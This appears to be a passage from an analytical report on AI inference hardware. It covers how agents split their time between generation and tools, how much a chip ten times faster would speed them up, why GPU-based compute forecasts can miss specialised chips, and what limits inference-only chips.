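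Many agents spend far less of their time that way, although the measurements vary widely. Models took up 71% to 98% of the running time on the benchmarks in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), and tools took 16% to 37% on three other workloads in *SPORK* (2026). Coding agents spend longer waiting for tools. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), tools and starting up took 55% to 60% of their time. In the real coding sessions in *TraceLab* (2026), tools took about 60% of the time between a request and its answer. Tools took 54% to 73% of the time for the agents in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). The most relevant case is an automated research agent in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which spent 90% of its time running experiments.

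Suppose each agent has 24 hours of work to do in strict order, and a new chip generates text ten times as fast:

| Kind of work | Share of time spent generating | Time needed with the new chip | Speed-up | Speed-up if generation were instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with the least waiting | 98% | 2.8 hours | 8.5 | 50 |
| Benchmark with more waiting | 71% | 8.7 hours | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Real coding requests | 40% | 15.4 hours | 1.6 | 1.7 |
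| Tasks that mostly run code | 27% | 18.2 hours | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Automated research | 10% | 21.8 hours | 1.1 | 1.1 |

For the research agent, even an infinitely fast model would save less than two and a half hours a day. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let its researchers run several rounds of experiments in a working day instead of one overnight. That is possible if the agents spend most of the night gathering and summarising information, but not if the experiments themselves take all night.

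People can slow an agent down even more than tools do. In *TraceLab*'s sessions, the agent spent 92.3% of the time waiting for its user and 3.3% on generation. Making generation ten times as fast would shorten such a session by about 3%.

The research agent could instead use the extra speed to think more. It now thinks for 2.4 hours a day, and on the new chip it could do 24 hours' worth of thinking in that time. If this helped it choose better experiments, it might need fewer of them, and research could speed up by much more than 10%. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

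Chips that speed up the experiments would help more directly. AI experiments often consist of training small models, so a chip that trained them ten times as fast would cut the research agent's day to 4.6 hours. If generation were faster too, it would fall to 2.4 hours. Chips that only do inference can't provide most of this gain.

### What forecasts based on GPUs can miss

A jump from new hardware might surprise people because they were measuring the wrong chips. In 2026 a chip engineer and an AI governance researcher argued that most forecasts of AI computing power extend trends in a few GPU specifications, such as rated speed and HBM bandwidth. These specifications are of little use for judging chips that work differently. For example, the total HBM bandwidth of all AI chips sold has been growing about fourfold each year, but Groq's chips and Trainium3SR contain no HBM, so they add nothing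 to that total however fast they are.

They also consider a forecast of how much electricity a leading laboratory will need, which assumes that its chips will be about as efficient as Nvidia's. If a chip that calculated inside or beside its memory used much less power, the laboratory could do far more computation with the same electricity. They recommend a separate forecast for each kind of chip, based on whatever currently limits it. For Cerebras this might be the number of wafers that TSMC can process, while for GPUs it might be how much of their rated speed programmers can use.

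This matters for regulation because some laws and export controls apply only above a certain number of operations or a certain chip speed. A system trained on unusual hardware could be more capable than one would expect from those figures.

They concede that GPUs will probably remain dominant until 2028, so forecasts up to then may not be far wrong. A forecaster's surprise is also poor evidence of a sudden jump. If specialised chips improved steadily for three years while forecasters tracked only GPUs, the result would look sudden to them even though the improvement was gradual. Tests of what AI systems can do would show the improvement as it happened, but couldn't be used to predict it.

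### What limits the gain

Models change faster than chips do. Forkast dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to 3 September 2026, three weeks after OpenAI previewed Ultrafast with GPT-5.6 Sol. A chip with one model built in can't run a newer one. Even if it ran its model ten times as efficiently as a GPU, newer models on ordinary GPUs would catch up in about 15 months at the recent pace of algorithmic progress.

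Inference chips are also of limited use in creating better models. Amazon, for instance, built Trainium3SR purely for inference and still relies on its other chips for training. Inference chips could speed up part of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and then learns from the best ones. They can produce the attempts, but other chips still have to update the weights.

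Very fast chips also use a lot of silicon. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would fill the memory of at least 23 Cerebras wafers. Each wafer has room for roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, so the model would occupy as much silicon as nearly 1,400 GPUs, although 13 H100s have enough memory to hold it. The wafers would do far more computation than those 13 GPUs, but a foundry with no spare capacity would have to make many fewer GPUs to produce them. If the shortage is in HBM rather than in wafers, though, chips that need no HBM could add to the world's computing power without displacing any GPUs.
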